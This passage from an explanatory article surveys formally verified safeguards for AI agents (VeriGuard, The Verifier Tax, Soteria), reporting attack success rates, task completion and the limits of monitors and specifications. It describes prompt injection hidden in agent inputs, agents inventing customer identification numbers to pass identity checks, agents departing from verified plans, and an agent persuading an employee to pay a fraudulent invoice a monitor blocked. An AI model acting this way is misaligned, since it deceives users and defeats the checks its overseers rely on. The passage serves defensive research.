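Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) went further in *VeriGuard* and verified the code that enforces the rules. A language model writes a policy function in Python and a list of constraints, and a program verifier proves that the function satisfies the constraints. While the agent works, another language model fills in the function's inputs. The proof therefore covers step 4 of the invoice check but not steps 1 to 3. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that users have to confirm by hand that the constraints match what they intended.

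VeriGuard was tested on attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time on average without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A language model that simply judged each action also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks under that defence, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the figures were 68.3% and 85.1%, and it completed nearly every task when there was neither an attack nor a defence.

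In a breakdown of VeriGuard's parts, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the formal verification step, so these results are not evidence that the proof itself improved security. A proof might still help against attacks outside the benchmark, but testing that would require attackers who adapt to the defence.

The response to a violation greatly affected how many tasks the agent completed. Ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent what was wrong and letting it make a new plan preserved most of its usefulness but let 11.9% of attacks through. Miculicich and colleagues got the best results by both warning the agent and blocking the suspicious tool call.

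### When the agent cannot recover

An agent blocked from taking a bad action often fails to find a good one. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Safety checks blocked as many as 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a rule. In many violations, agents invented a customer's identification number to get past the identity check. After a block, agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the harder shop tasks. The checks also doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed.

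This experiment provides little evidence about formal methods, because the checker was a language model following written instructions. The checking was also lenient, since the system carried out the agent's last proposal after three failed attempts in one turn. Blocking every proposal that failed the check would have prevented those violations, but it would not have helped the agents finish their work.

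Soteria tries to solve this problem by verifying a plan before the agent acts. The language model writes the plan as a set of steps and branches. The Dafny verifier then tries to prove that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy. If a proof fails, the model revises the plan. A monitor also checks every action, and when it blocks one, the agent can look up the next step in the plan.

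Plans also let a verifier enforce rules about what an agent must do later. Suppose an agent must read a file back after changing it. A monitor that checks only past actions can't determine whether the agent will do so, but a verifier can reject a plan that leaves out this step.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks and found no rule violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the shop tasks. The best alternative completed 56% and 46.5% without a violation. On a third set of tasks, which involved files, documents and command lines, the same model completed 30.2% without any safeguards, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without breaking a rule. Soteria also raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to about $0.80.

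The zero violations come mainly from the monitor. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini still broke rules at least ten times when working from verified plans on the 50 airline tasks, because an agent can depart from its plan. The monitor blocks any action that violates a formula, so a score of zero is nearly guaranteed by design. This shows that the enforcement works, but the formulas could still be wrong. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while examining the results, so tasks they had not examined might well expose further mistakes.

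The formulas cover only rules that a monitor can enforce from the record of tool calls. The airline agent cannot issue a refund that breaks the policy, but it could wrongly tell a passenger that no refund is available.

### Can narrow guarantees widen?

Dalrymple and colleagues expect useful partial successes even if their most ambitious proposals fail. They also argue that the work per system would fall over time, because developers could check new AI systems against existing specifications. Soteria gives some support for this. Writing and checking the formulas took a few hours for each set of tasks, and the same rules were then used with four models.

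Verified components can also make larger plans easier to verify. Delgrange and colleagues gave the planner a library of verified procedures, such as cancelling a booking, that it could use as single steps. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without it. He hopes that agents will one day assemble verified components in this way to handle situations nobody anticipated.

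However, the chatbot shows how much harder specifications are to write as AI systems become more general. Delgrange points out that methods for constructing a provably correct policy need an explicit, finite model of the environment, and that searching such a model exhaustively is impractical in open-ended domains. Tools also become harder to specify as they become more general. A payment tool's description can specify exactly what the tool does, but a web browser's can specify little more than that a click leads to another page, even though that click might close an advertisement or buy a car.

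Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and send emails can leak the files. Since 1,000 tools form 999,000 ordered pairs, rules have to cover many pairs at once. One rule against sending private data to outsiders covers every pair that ends in an email, if the monitor tracks where the data came from. Likewise, the same rules for paying invoices apply whether the agent is buying pipes or a cake. An agent can therefore be very general and still have useful guarantees, as long as its important effects pass through a few well-understood tools.

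Effects that pass through people are the hardest for a specification to cover. If the monitor blocks payment of a fraudster's invoice, the agent can still write to an employee and make a convincing case for paying it by hand. Ruling this out would require predicting what the employee will believe, which is the same problem that arises with chatbots.
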